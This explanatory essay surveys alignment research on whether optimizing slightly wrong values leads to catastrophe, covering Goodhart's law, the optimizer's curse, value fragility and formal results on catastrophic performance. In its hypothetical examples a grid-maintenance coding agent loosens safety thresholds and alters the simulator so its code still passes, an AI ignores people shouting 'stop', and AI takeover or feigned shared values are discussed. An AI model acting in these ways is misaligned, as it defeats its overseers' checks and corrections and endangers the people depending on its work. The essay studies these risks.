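# Whether optimizing slightly wrong values causes catastrophe without adversarial search

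## The claim and the terms it uses

AI alignment studies how to build AI systems that do what people want. One of its older worries is that a system with slightly wrong values, if it pursues them hard enough, will reach a situation where the small error matters a great deal. The system in this case sincerely pursues its values, bears no ill will toward anyone, and is not looking for loopholes. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of AI agents, describes optimization as an amplifier of small gaps between what people say they want and what they really want.

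Researchers disagree about how much harm would come from optimizing slightly wrong values. Some expect catastrophe, some expect a result that is merely worse than hoped, and others think the outcome depends on whether the flaw is in a goal or in a constraint on action. These views don't depend on the system malfunctioning. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses "accidental" for harm that nobody intended, including harm from a system that carries out its assigned task effectively.

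### The argument in four premises

1. The system's values are slightly wrong.
2. The system optimizes those values hard.
3. Hard optimization reaches outcomes where the error is large.
4. The loss at those outcomes is catastrophic, and nobody corrects it in time.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs a closely related argument, which he finds in the background of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In his version, AI systems end up with motivations that are not "exactly right", so they most want a world that humans would find basically worthless, and superintelligent systems can take over the world and get it. The takeover step corresponds to "nobody corrects it in time" above. A family that picks the wrong school can correct the mistake by moving the child next year. An AI system's mistake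 goes uncorrected only if the system acts too fast, or from too strong a position, for anyone to step in, and a small error in its values does not by itself give it that speed or power.

People who think sincere optimization is enough to cause catastrophe accept all four premises, at least for very capable systems with a fixed goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) defend this position in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* for objectives that judge a system only by the outcomes it produces. They concede that most known cases of reward hacking, where a system scores well on its objective in a way its designers did not intend, have been benign, and that designers can typically fix the objective afterwards. But they worry that nobody can list all the possible failures in advance. They limit their result to objectives that the designer sets once, at the start, and leave open when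 continually updating the objective would avert the catastrophe. So even this view has to assume the second half of premise 4.

People who think small errors do little harm reject premise 3. They agree that searching for high scores tends to select overrated options (statisticians call this the optimizer's curse), but an overrated option can still be good. If very large errors are rare enough, the result is disappointing but not catastrophic.

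Carlsmith's own objection is to premise 2. He grants value fragility, the claim that optimizing long-term values extremely hard leads somewhere roughly worthless if those values are not exactly right. But he denies that anyone needs to build a system that does this. He wants AI that follows instructions and rejects options for going rogue. He thinks a motivation to refuse certain actions can be quite flawed, even alien, and still produce safe behaviour on the inputs the system receives.

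### True value, proxy, error and optimization pressure

Suppose two parents choose a school by its average test score. They care about how well their child will do there, which includes friendships and curiosity as well as learning. That is the true value, V. The test score is the proxy, U, which resembles V and guides their choice. Both are on a scale from 0 to 100, and the error is U minus V. A school with a U of 80 and a V of 70 has an error of +10, so the score overrates it. Another school with a U of 70 and a V of 78 has an error of −8, so the score underrates it. The parents choose the first school, even though their child would do better at the second.

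Optimization pressure is how strongly the choice favours high U. Parents who compare three nearby schools apply a little of it, while parents who search three thousand schools and move house for the top score apply a lot.

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) represent the strength of optimization as a number, k. One of their examples is the Boltzmann optimizer, which gives each state of the world a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(kU), where U is the function being optimized. At k = 0 the probabilities keep their starting values, and as k grows the probability concentrates on the state with the highest U. Marklund and colleagues use a similar parameter, λ, which weighs the expected proxy reward against the distance between the system's behaviour and a harmless default. When each choice has a certain outcome,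 the two definitions lead to the same exponential formula.

Cross and colleagues also illustrate the dial with a small example. An agent controls two switches at a railway junction where two trains are arriving.

| Setting of the switches | True value (V) | Proxy (U) |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

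If all four settings start out equally likely, the probability of a crash is 25%. Under the Boltzmann formula, it rises to about 31% at k = 1, 70% at k = 10 and over 99% at k = 50, while the expected true value falls from 0.5 to almost zero. The proxy is exactly right about three of the four settings. One wrong setting in four is not a slight error, and the example is designed to put that error in the worst possible place. But it shows that agreement on most outcomes gives no protection if the disagreement is at the top of the ranking.

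### Four ways a proxy fails

This kind of failure is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) split it into four mechanisms. They call whoever selects or acts on the proxy the "regulator" (in the school case, the parents).

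- *Regressional Goodhart*: selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise. The school with the top score is probably a good school that also had a lucky year, so its V is predictably lower than its U.
- *Extremal Goodhart*: selection reaches cases unlike the ones where the proxy and the goal went together. Among ordinary schools better teaching may raise scores, but the very highest scores may belong to schools that admit only children who already test well.
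- *Causal Goodhart*: the regulator acts on the proxy in a way that bypasses the goal. A teacher who wants pupils to learn, and who drills them in test technique, raises the score without raising what the score used to indicate.
- *Adversarial Goodhart*: another agent with different goals exploits the regulator's reliance on the proxy. A school that knows parents go by test scores tells its weakest pupils to stay home on test day.

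Regressional and extremal Goodhart need only selection. Manheim and Garrabrant model the regressional case as a goal plus normally distributed noise, with a regulator keeping everything above some threshold and no other party involved. They trace the extremal case either to a model too simple to hold outside the range it was fitted to, or to a real change in how the world works beyond some point. Causal Goodhart does involve an action, but the regulator takes it and can do so in good faith.

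Demski and Garrabrant add that the four types of failure tend, roughly, to appear in order as optimization increases, with regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. Extremal failures may be undetectable under weak optimization, so tests at that level may not predict how a system will behave under stronger optimization.

Which category a case falls into depends on who counts as the regulator. In Manheim and Garrabrant's paper, a teacher who alters grades is a causal case if the teacher is the regulator and a different case if the teacher is an agent working under one. The same ambiguity affects AI. If the designers are the regulator and care about V, then a system that cares about U is an agent with different goals, and one could classify the whole four-premise argument as "adversarial". If the system itself is the regulator, acting on its own imperfect estimate of what is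 good, the same behaviour can fall into the other three categories, though it is just as dangerous.

### Three meanings of "adversarial"

Much of the disagreement over whether this problem is adversarial comes from people using the word for different things.

Sometimes "adversarial" means that there is a second agent with other goals, like a school that hides its weak pupils. The school need not want to hurt anyone. It wants enrolments, and to get them it has to do well on the proxy that parents use to judge schools.

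Adversarial search sometimes means that a system has a model of a rule or an overseer and looks for gaps. Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid, with a reward based on the number of outages and on passing simulation tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then modifies the simulator so that its code still passes. It can loosen the thresholds without considering oversight, because fewer shutdowns mean fewer outages. Changing the simulator looks much more like an attack on the check, but a system that ranked every available action by its reward could also do that without any interest in deceiving its operators. An observer therefore can't tell from the behaviour alone which kind of search produced it.

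People also sometimes call a failure adversarial when a neutral search returns an error as its best result. In the railway case, a program that sorted the four settings by U and took the top one would choose the crash. The program has no representation of V, so it could not be searching for differences between U and V.

The four-premise argument is about neutral search. If only a search aimed at the gap finds the large errors, premise 3 fails for a sincere system. But Demski and Garrabrant note that a large and rich enough space of options is bound to contain some that themselves carry out adversarial strategies, so a search that begins as neutral can end up putting an adversarial option in control. Similarly, a company that hires whichever applicant scores best may hire a fraudster even if it has no interest in fraud.

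### Four grades of outcome

"Optimizing the wrong thing goes badly" can mean at least four different things, and an argument for a mild one is no argument for a severe one. The dividing line is the baseline, meaning the true value that people would have got without the system. For software running an energy grid, the grades might look like this:

| Outcome | True value compared with the baseline | Example |
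|---|---|---|
| Less gain than expected | Above it, but below the forecast | Reliability improves by 10% when the forecast was 30% |
| No gain | Equal to it | The grid runs as well as it did under human managers |
| A loss against the starting point | Below it | Blackouts become somewhat more common |
| Loss of nearly everything of value | Far below it | The grid collapses and the society that depends on it goes too |

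Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, give the lower grades a scale. They point out that theorists usually measure performance against the best possible result, and a system can fall well short of the best and still do a lot of good. Falling below the baseline is worse than that, but a robot that knocks over a vase has fallen below the baseline too. So they add another reference point, the "orthogonal value", which is roughly the value of a world that has nothing to do with human preferences. In the building game Minecraft it might be a map filled with random blocks where a city used to be. They then call performance η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

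V ≤ baseline − η × (baseline − orthogonal value).

At η = 0, any result at or below the baseline qualifies as a catastrophe. At η = 1, a result qualifies only if the system has undone everything that made the world better than an arbitrary one. The worst possible case is even worse than that. The paper's example is a player with a phobia of spiders who gets a city of giant spider-shaped buildings, which a malicious agent might build but an indifferent one almost certainly would not.

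The baseline includes the progress that people would have made later. In Marklund and colleagues' toy grid environment, the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. About 4.1 of the 7.8 comes from the state of the world when the agent arrives, and the other 3.7 comes from improvements people are expected to make later. By the formula, a system that only froze that world in place would be about 47% of the way to total loss.

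Other papers define catastrophe differently. Cross and colleagues call a proxy "catastrophic" if it drives true value to the lowest level of any possible state, and "η-catastrophic" if it only keeps true value at or below some number η in the limit of strong optimization. The value of η is not tied to the baseline. In the railway case, a proxy that scored "only train 2 turns" highest would deliver a true value of 0.7 and count as 0.8-catastrophic, even though setting the switches at random is worth just 0.5 on average. Marklund and colleagues, in their paper on consequentialist objectives, allow any threshold from slightly above what an agent with an unrelated goal would achieve up to the value of the starting point. At the top of that range, knocking over the vase would count as a catastrophe.

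## The case that sincere optimization is enough

People who think sincere optimization is enough for catastrophe usually start from the claim that human values have many parts and that losing one can ruin the result. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine a mind with almost all human values but without boredom, the wish to avoid repeating the same thing. He thought such a mind would find one excellent experience and replay it forever.

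Suppose a system plans a million experiences, each worth between 0 and 10. The correct values, V, count an experience only the first time it happens, while the system's values, U, count every repetition. A plan with no repetition whose experiences average 6 scores 6 million on both. A plan that repeats one perfect experience a million times scores 10 million on U and 10 on V, so the system chooses it. U and V agree about every plan without repetition, so designers who tested the system only on such plans would find no error.

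Yudkowsky gave two more examples. A mind that valued the feeling of discovery or love, but didn't care whether the discovery or love was real, would produce only the feelings. A mind that valued real discoveries but not anyone's experience of them might fill the universe with research that nobody enjoys, though he was unsure whether that is possible. In another essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, he wrote that sympathy, boredom and consciousness would come first on his list of qualities whose loss would destroy most of the future's expected value. He claimed that more than one value is fatal to leave out, but not that every value is.

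*Value is Fragile* illustrates this claim more than it proves it. Yudkowsky wrote that the full defence rests on about three quarters of his posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. He did answer one natural objection, that any intelligent agent would keep boredom because it is useful. He replied that an efficient agent explores only as long as exploring is worthwhile, then repeatedly uses the best option it has found.

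A commenter in *What is human morals and metamorals?*, a LessWrong thread about the essay, agreed that relentlessly optimizing an imprecise value function would probably produce a dull universe, but thought this could happen only if one agent gained and kept an overwhelming advantage over everything else. If many agents with different values compete, none of them can fill the future with its favourite experience. The essay's conclusion therefore depends on the takeover step in premise 4 as well as on the fragility of value.

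### When a small error is enough

Leaving out boredom altogether is arguably not a small error. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) points out that a system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would also be misaligned. He thinks catastrophe requires much stronger misalignment. The system might give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or value some other goal so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs that harm. He calls the second possibility "rapid swamping".

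But a small error can cause rapid swamping if it adds up. In the boredom example, U overrates each repetition by at most 10 points, and the total error approaches 10 million only because there are a million repetitions. Valuing green tea slightly too much would be harmless in a system that serves one household, but it might be harmful in one that could convert a continent to tea plantations, unless the system's other values limited how much tea was worth having.

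Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, constructed a case where a small error in one place leads to the worst possible behaviour. It has three states, which one can picture as home, a queue and a concert. Each step at home is worth 0, each step in the queue is worth −1, and the concert is worth a large amount, M. Someone who goes from the queue to the concert then returns home, and getting back to the queue takes a long time.

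Suppose M is 100 and each attempt to get from home to the queue succeeds one time in a thousand. A full round then takes about 1,002 steps and earns 99, or about 0.1 per step. Now suppose the proxy gives the queue +5 instead of −1. Under the proxy, standing in the queue forever earns 5 per step, while going to concerts still earns only about 0.1. The system stays in the queue and gets a true value of −1 per step, which is worse than never leaving home. Even a proxy value of +0.2 for the queue would keep it there, an error of 1.2 on a scale from −1 to 100.

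A system might learn this kind of error because people often choose things as a means to something else. In the paper's example, Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, and her AI assistant has to work out whether she enjoys vegetables or only wants to be healthy. A common method of learning rewards from human choices fails to separate the two. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and comparisons between single steps, this method rewards a state according to how much good it leads to later, so the queue gets a high reward because it leads to the concert.

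The paper acknowledges that its theorem about slight errors covers only the three-state example, and that its definition of the error is probably too strict for real settings. According to the paper, similar trouble is likely wherever the best states are hard to revisit and a useful but unpleasant state is easy to stay in. This applies to some environments and some errors, but doesn't show that small errors are dangerous in general.

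### Goodhart's Curse

Somebody built the trap in the queue example, but Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry on a reference site that covers AI alignment, gives a reason to expect a strong optimizer to find traps that nobody planned. Yudkowsky coined the name, which combines the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law. An agent that neutrally seeks very high U will tend to end up where U overstates V, because overstating V is one way for U to be high. The entry contrasts this agent with an evil genie, which knows what the wisher meant and looks for a way to grant the wish while defeating its purpose.

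Arbital illustrates the optimizer's curse with ten possible actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the errors in the agent's estimates of them have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and the errors have a standard deviation of $100. All the estimates are right on average. An agent that takes the action with the highest estimate will choose one of the bad five about 90% of the time, and its average result is about −$17. Choosing at random would average −$5. So even with unbiased estimates, a neutral search can do worse than random choice when the options with the least certain estimates are also bad.

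"The Optimizer's Curse" also proposes a remedy. An agent that knows which estimates are noisy can discount them, and in this example it would then choose one of the $10 actions. Arbital replies that the agent's beliefs about the noise can also contain errors, and that a wide enough search will find those errors too. More options make the problem worse, because the highest of a billion estimates is likely to contain a larger error than the highest of ten. The problem remains even if the system never lists its options, because a method that increases U step by step will also move toward errors that raise U.

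Another proposed remedy is for the AI to treat its values as uncertain and be careful where it might be wrong. Arbital's answer is a story about an AI whose designers define human values by some formal procedure applied to human brains. At first the AI knows little about brains, so it listens to people and stops when they object. Later it scans a brain in detail and works out that the procedure implies giving everyone heroin. It is no longer uncertain, so it learns nothing new when people shout "stop". The uncertainty protected people only while the AI was ignorant, because the flaw was in the definition and learning more facts couldn't fix it.

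An AI could instead be so cautious that it never underestimated the gap between U and V. Arbital warns that such an AI might never act, or that its programmers would find the caution so inconvenient that they switched it off in cases that seemed safe.

According to the entry, nobody has convincingly stated the exact conditions for Goodhart's Curse. It includes a counterexample, credited to Scott Garrabrant, in which U and V follow a two-dimensional normal distribution and are positively correlated. Choosing the highest U is then still the best way to get a high V. With a correlation of 0.8, an option five standard deviations above average on U is, on average, four above on V. V falls short of U, as the optimizer's curse predicts, but the result is still very good. Goodhart's Curse therefore explains why a neutral search would favour overrated options, but not how bad those options are.

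### Mistakes about cause and effect

David Manheim, who wrote the four-part classification of Goodhart effects with Garrabrant, thinks the non-adversarial types could cause serious accidents. His *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* (2018), which he describes as provisional, presents regressional and extremal failures as mistakes that designers already know how to avoid, at least in principle. They can limit how hard a system optimizes, let people correct the measure while the system runs, and check the results independently before the system operates in unfamiliar conditions. He concludes that nobody should allow unconstrained optimization of a fixed metric. He accepts that such optimization is dangerous, but thinks people can decide not to build systems that do it.

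Causal failures worry him more. In his example, a planner sees birds eating crops and removes the birds. The birds were also eating other pests, so removing them changes the system that the plan depended on. The planner sincerely wanted a better harvest and followed the available model of farming exactly.

Slowing down may not help with this kind of mistake. A system that tries to limit its side effects predicts them with the same faulty model, so it will underestimate them. People who review the plan may share the misunderstanding. In the comments, Manheim imagines someone asking an AI for a glass of water. The AI serves equal amounts of ordinary and heavy water because water comes in both forms. The person can't tell the difference, and the harm takes months to appear, so immediate feedback wouldn't reveal the mistake.

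Manheim also predicts that causal failures will appear when developers fully deploy more advanced systems, not in earlier, limited tests. In the systems in use when he wrote, people typically used their own understanding of causes to choose which actions a system could take. Test environments are usually well specified and lack the complex, half-understood causes that make the problem hard. A system that can act freely in a complicated world has neither protection. If he is right, good test results are weak evidence that a system will avoid this type of failure. But he claims only that the consequences are *sometimes* very bad, and he doesn't estimate how often.

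### How much a designer would have to specify

None of these arguments measures how much information about V an objective needs to be safe. Marklund and colleagues try to measure this in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They start with two kinds of ignorant agent.

An agent with an *uninformed policy* acts without knowing anything about its environment or what people want. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network would fall over and lie on the floor. The *contemporary value* is the highest average V that an uninformed policy can achieve. It roughly corresponds to the world before anyone deploys an AI.

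The *primordial value* is the best average V that an agent can achieve when it knows its environment thoroughly but its objective contains no information about what people want. A hypothetical example is a superintelligent robot that maximizes the output of an untrained network connected to its cameras. The robot would do everything in its power to produce the images that the network happened to score highly, and the resulting world might look nothing like ours.

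For the coding agent that maintains a power grid, the contemporary value is the value of the grid as people run it now. An agent that did nothing would preserve that value, and one that acted at random would probably preserve most of it, because even getting a code change accepted takes skill. The danger comes from an agent that is good at achieving what it wants.

The safety threshold lies between these two values. Theorem 1 gives a lower limit on the information about V that U must contain for the agent's average performance to stay above it:

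bits needed ≥ KL factor ÷ highest attainability

The *attainability* of an outcome is the chance that an agent that knew its environment could bring that outcome about if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. The *KL factor*, named after a statistical measure called Kullback–Leibler divergence, depends on how far the threshold p is above a "primordial term" q, which is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation:

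KL factor = p × log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) × log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

A shopping list illustrates the reason for dividing by attainability. Someone who sends a friend to a shop without knowing what is in stock has to list substitutes, and the less likely each item is to be available, the longer the list has to be. Similarly, a designer who doesn't know which outcomes will be possible must give the agent good alternatives for every situation it might face.

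In a simplified version of the proof, the outcomes fall at random into a million groups, and the environment makes only one group available. One outcome in a hundred is safe. The agent takes the available outcome with the highest U, so if U carries no information about V, the result is safe 1% of the time. Raising that to 50% requires about 2.3 bits of information about the top-ranked outcome in the group. The designer doesn't know which group will be available, so they must provide that much information for each of the million groups.

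### Putting numbers into the theorem

With a threshold of 0.5 and a primordial term of 0.01, the KL factor is about 2.33 bits. If the highest attainability is one in a million, the designer must supply at least 2.33 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes, roughly the plain text of a short novel. If the designer could communicate only by choosing between pairs of outcomes, each choice would carry at most one bit, so the designer would have to make at least 2.3 million choices, which is a large project but not an impossible one.

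The theorem doesn't say that 0.3 megabytes would be enough. It gives only a minimum, and the real requirement could be much higher. But a minimum this low can't show that writing a safe objective is impractical. These are the minimums for some other inputs, with the threshold still at 0.5:

| Highest attainability | Primordial term | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.01 | 0.3 megabytes |
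| One in a million | 0.000001 | 1.1 megabytes |
| One in a million | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 21 megabytes |
| One in a billion | 0.01 | 0.3 gigabytes |
| One in a trillion | 0.01 | 0.3 terabytes |
| One in a quintillion (10¹⁸) | 0.01 | 0.3 million terabytes |

Shrinking the primordial term makes little difference because the formula takes its logarithm. With attainability at one in a million, the term would have to fall to about 10 to the power of minus 4.8 million for the minimum to reach one terabyte. Attainability matters far more, since dividing it by a thousand multiplies the minimum by a thousand. With the term at 0.01, the minimum reaches a terabyte when attainability is about one in 3.4 trillion.

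Marklund and colleagues give much larger totals for the coding agent. In their model, an outcome is a record of everything the agent will observe, including requests, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might need to list millions or billions of outcomes. They offer both figures as illustrations and report no measurements to support them.

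The terabyte figure also seems to measure the information needed to describe an entire outcome, rather than the information needed to identify a safe one, which can be far less. By the paper's formula, identifying a safe outcome takes 20 bits if about one in a million is safe, however long the record is. It would take terabytes only if safety depended on trillions of details in the record, but most of them, such as the wording of a request or the time of a login, have no effect on whether the lights stay on.

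But extremely low attainability is easy to justify for complete records. Suppose the record includes a thousand customer decisions that the agent can't influence, each equally likely to go either way. No agent could then produce one particular record with a probability above 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and the theorem's minimum would be more than any computer could store.

But Theorem 1 also assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learned one record is acceptable would learn nothing about another record that differs by a single customer's decision. The paper acknowledges this limitation and offers Theorem 2 in response. Theorem 2 sorts outcomes into groups whose members share the same true value, while the values of different groups remain independent. The formula is the same, except that attainability now refers to reaching any outcome in a group.

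If none of the thousand customer decisions matters, all the records that differ only in those decisions belong to one group, and the agent might be able to reach that group almost every time. The minimum could then fall from an astronomical number to a few bits.

The paper's reply is that generalization is unlikely to solve the problem. The argument assumes an environment without randomness, in which every outcome in a group is equally attainable. A group is then no easier to reach than any one of its members, so if single outcomes have an attainability of one in a million, groups do too. But these assumptions exclude the case where grouping would help, in which each outcome is unlikely but the group as a whole is nearly certain. The argument therefore shows that grouping *might* not help, but not that it usually won't.

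The groups also can't all have very low attainability. Every possible future belongs to some group, so if there are only a thousand groups, at least one must have an attainability of one in a thousand or more. For every group to be as low as one in a trillion, there must be at least a trillion kinds of outcome whose values are independent of one another. Yudkowsky's argument that human values are complicated gives some reason to expect a large number, but complicated values can still be related. Someone who knows that a blackout in one district is bad knows a good deal about a blackout in the next. The limit depends mostly on how many independent kinds there are, which neither *Value is Fragile* nor the theorem establishes.

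Surprisingly, giving an agent more ways to act lowers the minimum in this model, because it makes outcomes more attainable. If the agent could bring about any outcome, the designer would only have to describe one good one. The difficulty is that the designer must fix the objective before knowing what will be possible, while the agent can act after finding out.

For the same reason, the result depends on nobody changing the objective later. The theorem also assumes that U contains no information about the environment beyond what follows from V, so the designer can't tailor U to the particular world the agent will enter. In practice, a designer could give feedback while the agent works, or the agent could ask about outcomes it was unsure of and learn from its surroundings what people want. The authors think these methods would make the designer's task easier. They also prove that an agent that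 optimizes only weakly can do better than the contemporary value with very little information about V.

The theorem doesn't directly cover many AI systems that companies deploy today, either. Developers often train a system for a limited time and then freeze its parameters, so it isn't explicitly maximizing an objective when people use it. Some researchers worry that such a system might still act as though it were maximizing one. Marklund and colleagues leave the question of when frozen systems are safe to future work.

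## The case that small errors cost little

People who think small errors do little harm point out that an overrated option can still be good. The restaurant with the best reviews in town is probably a little worse than its reviews suggest, but it is still likely to be one of the better places to eat.

The statistics behind this view come from Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer’s Curse*. In their simplest case, someone compares three options that are all really worth 0. Each estimate is right on average but has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the person expects to gain 0.85 and gains nothing. Smith and Winkler call this gap the expected disappointment. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, reprints their figures for up to ten options, and the same calculation extends to longer searches:

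| Options compared | Expected disappointment, in standard deviations of the error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 |

Going from ten options to a million only about triples the disappointment. The person loses nothing by choosing the highest estimate, because every option is worth the same. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes this point in *The optimizer's curse* (2026). The curse makes the forecast too optimistic without making the decision bad.

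Choosing the highest estimate helps when the options differ in true value. Suppose the three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, with the same errors as before. Someone who takes the highest estimate finds the best option 73% of the time. On average they expect about 1.2 and get about 0.7, while choosing at random would get them 0. Smith and Winkler reported this disappointment as 0.22 in 2006, then corrected it to 0.54 in 2007 after finding a mistake in their simulation. It falls to 0.21 when neighbouring options are 2 apart and to 0.07 when they are 3 apart, because an error then has to be very large to put the wrong option on top.

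The average disappointment is never negative as long as the estimates are right on average. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is no higher than the best option's. The chosen option is therefore overestimated by at least as much as the best one, whose error averages zero. This proof puts no upper limit on the disappointment, which depends on how the errors are distributed.

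Errors that all the options share do no harm. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is either 1 too high or 1 too low, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the higher estimate exceeds the truth by 0.5 on average. If the two estimates always err in the same direction, they are equal, and right on average. Smith and Winkler expected real errors to be partly shared, for example when every plan for developing an oil field relies on the same guess about how much oil it holds. An AI that overrated every future by the same amount would choose exactly as if its values were correct.

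### When the errors follow a normal distribution

Suppose the true values of the options follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The errors are independent of the true values and also follow a normal distribution, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The variance of U is then 1² + 0.5² = 1.25, and V accounts for 1 of that 1.25. So on average 80% of an option's score is real and 20% is error:

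expected V = U ÷ 1.25

A search that takes the highest score gives these average results:

| Options searched | Score of the winner (U) | Its true value (V) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.44 | 4.35 | 1.09 |

The shortfall grows as the search gets longer, as Goodhart's Curse predicts, but the true value grows four times as fast. A search with no error would find an option worth 3.24 among 1,000, and one worth 4.86 among a million. The flawed search gets about 89% of that value in both cases, even though its errors are not tiny.

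The winning option would very rarely be bad. The true value of an option that scores 3.62 follows a normal distribution around 2.90, with a standard deviation of about 0.45. That value would have to be more than six standard deviations below 2.90 for the option to be worse than average.

These results depend on the errors being normally distributed, since more searching can stop helping if extreme errors are more common. They also depend on how good an average option is. People have spent thousands of years making the world suit them, so a random rearrangement would presumably be much worse than leaving it alone. If the present world were worth 4 on this scale, the highest-scoring of 1,000 random alternatives would be worth about 1.1 less, and only a much longer search would find an improvement. A system that scored the present world accurately and could leave it unchanged would avoid this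 loss, because the highest-scoring alternative would score about 3.62, which is less than 4.

### Correcting the scores

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat an estimate as evidence about the true value. The decision maker first describes how good options of this kind tend to be (a prior distribution) and how accurate the estimates are. Bayes' rule combines this information with each estimate, and the decision maker ranks the options by the results. When everything is normal, this moves each score toward the prior average by multiplying its distance from that average by

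variance of V ÷ (variance of V + variance of the error).

In the example above, this factor is 1 ÷ 1.25, or 0.8. Someone who finds an option that scores 3.62 would then expect 2.90 and be right on average.

Ben-Haim asks where the decision maker would get these distributions. Suppose they think the standard deviation of the errors is 0.5 when it is really 1. The best of 1,000 options then scores about 4.58. They divide by 1.25 and expect 3.67, but they get 2.29.

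Correcting the scores improves the forecast without changing the choice if the same prior applies to every option and all the errors have the same variance. The correction then shrinks every score by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same.

This matters for the four-premise argument because a system whose values really are U has no reason to shrink its scores, since it aims for a high U and isn't trying to estimate V. When the errors are equally variable, it still picks the option that a well-informed human would have picked given the same scores, so its indifference to V does no harm beyond what the noise already causes.

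That stops being true when some scores are noisier than others. Muehlhauser (2011), in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, recommends Smith and Winkler's correction, and a commenter there illustrates it with boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labeled 50. Nine others hold 45 coins each, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die and range from 36 to 60. Someone who trusts the labels takes the box marked 60 and gets 45 coins, five fewer than they would get by discounting the noisy labels and taking the box marked 50.

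A longer search increases the loss. Suppose 500 options have errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, as before, and another 500 have errors with a standard deviation of 2. The highest score will almost always belong to an option in the second group, which scores about 6.8 on average and is worth about 1.4. The highest-scoring option in the first group scores only about 3.4 but is worth about 2.7. Dividing the second group's scores by 5 and the first group's by 1.25 would usually reverse the choice, but a system whose only goal was U would never make this adjustment.

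Even so, 1.4 is well above average. The result becomes harmful when the noisy options are also worse on average. If their true values were 3 lower, the highest-scoring one would still score about 3.8 and usually be chosen, but its true value would be about −1.6. Arbital's example with ten actions has the same structure.

Unfamiliar futures are hard to judge because nobody has seen anything similar, and most of them are probably bad. A designer who knew which futures were hard to judge could build a discount for them into the system's values. So the optimizer's curse can support either side of the dispute, depending on whether the options that are hardest to score are also the worst.

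### How close learned values might be

All these calculations start from an assumed size of error. Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, argued in 2019 that the errors in an AI system's values might be too small to cause a catastrophe. She noted that in the usual examples, such as Yudkowsky's, someone writes a description of human values and leaves out boredom or consciousness, whereas modern AI systems learn from data. A person describing a face from memory might forget to mention nostrils, but a system trained on many photographs is unlikely to leave them out. Grace guessed that values learned this way would be imperfect but much closer to human values than a written description would be.

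In 2022 she developed the comparison using a website of computer-generated portraits of people who don't exist. Almost none of the portraits had an obvious flaw, let alone a missing nose. She thought that if an AI learned her values as well as AI had learned faces, it might plausibly carry them out better than she did.

Grace also questioned the word "fragile". Yudkowsky's examples show that human values don't survive the complete loss of one part, but they don't show that a small change to that part would destroy them.

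The boredom example from the previous section supports her view if the error is smaller. Suppose the system counts each repeat at 10% of the first experience's value instead of at full value. Repeating a perfect experience, worth 10 the first time, then adds 1 to U. The system would use repetition only to replace new experiences worth less than 1, so each replacement would lose less than 1 in true value. A plan of a million experiences worth 6 million in total would lose less than a million. The system would choose endless repetition over the varied plan only if it counted repeats at more than 60%.

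Small errors do more harm in other cases. Grace said in 2022 that she didn't know how to describe a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic. Marklund and colleagues' example of the queue and the concert may be one, although it is artificial.

Grace also compared AI systems with people. People's values differ, and probably still would after very long reflection, so an AI might be slightly misaligned with one person and still fall within the range of human values. She thought that a future decided by such an AI would be no worse, in expectation, than one decided by some other human. This is reassuring only to someone who would trust a randomly chosen person with the whole future. No person has ever pursued their values with so much power and so little opposition, so history offers little evidence about how that would go.

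Grace thought the speed of a takeover mattered more than the exact size of the error. She agreed that imperfect values would be a big problem if an AI suddenly took over the world, though she wasn't convinced that even this would destroy everything of value. If AI systems gain influence gradually, people can modify them, change their roles and build better ones. The outcome then depends on whether people correct the systems faster than the systems gain influence. She pointed out that the world already has many individuals, companies and political processes whose aims don't match broad human values, and that laws and social pressure keep most of them in check.

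Critics replied that these checks work partly because no existing actor is much more powerful than all the others. No government has eliminated dissent, for example, and no army has stopped terrorism. An AI that grew stronger than most other actors combined would not face the same checks, even if it gained power slowly and each step seemed worthwhile when people agreed to it.

Critics also pointed out that an AI might only pretend to share its designers' values. Training would then not necessarily keep its real goals close to the intended ones, and they could be almost anything. However, deception by an AI with such goals is a different problem from optimizing slightly wrong values.

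### Typical faces and the highest-scoring face

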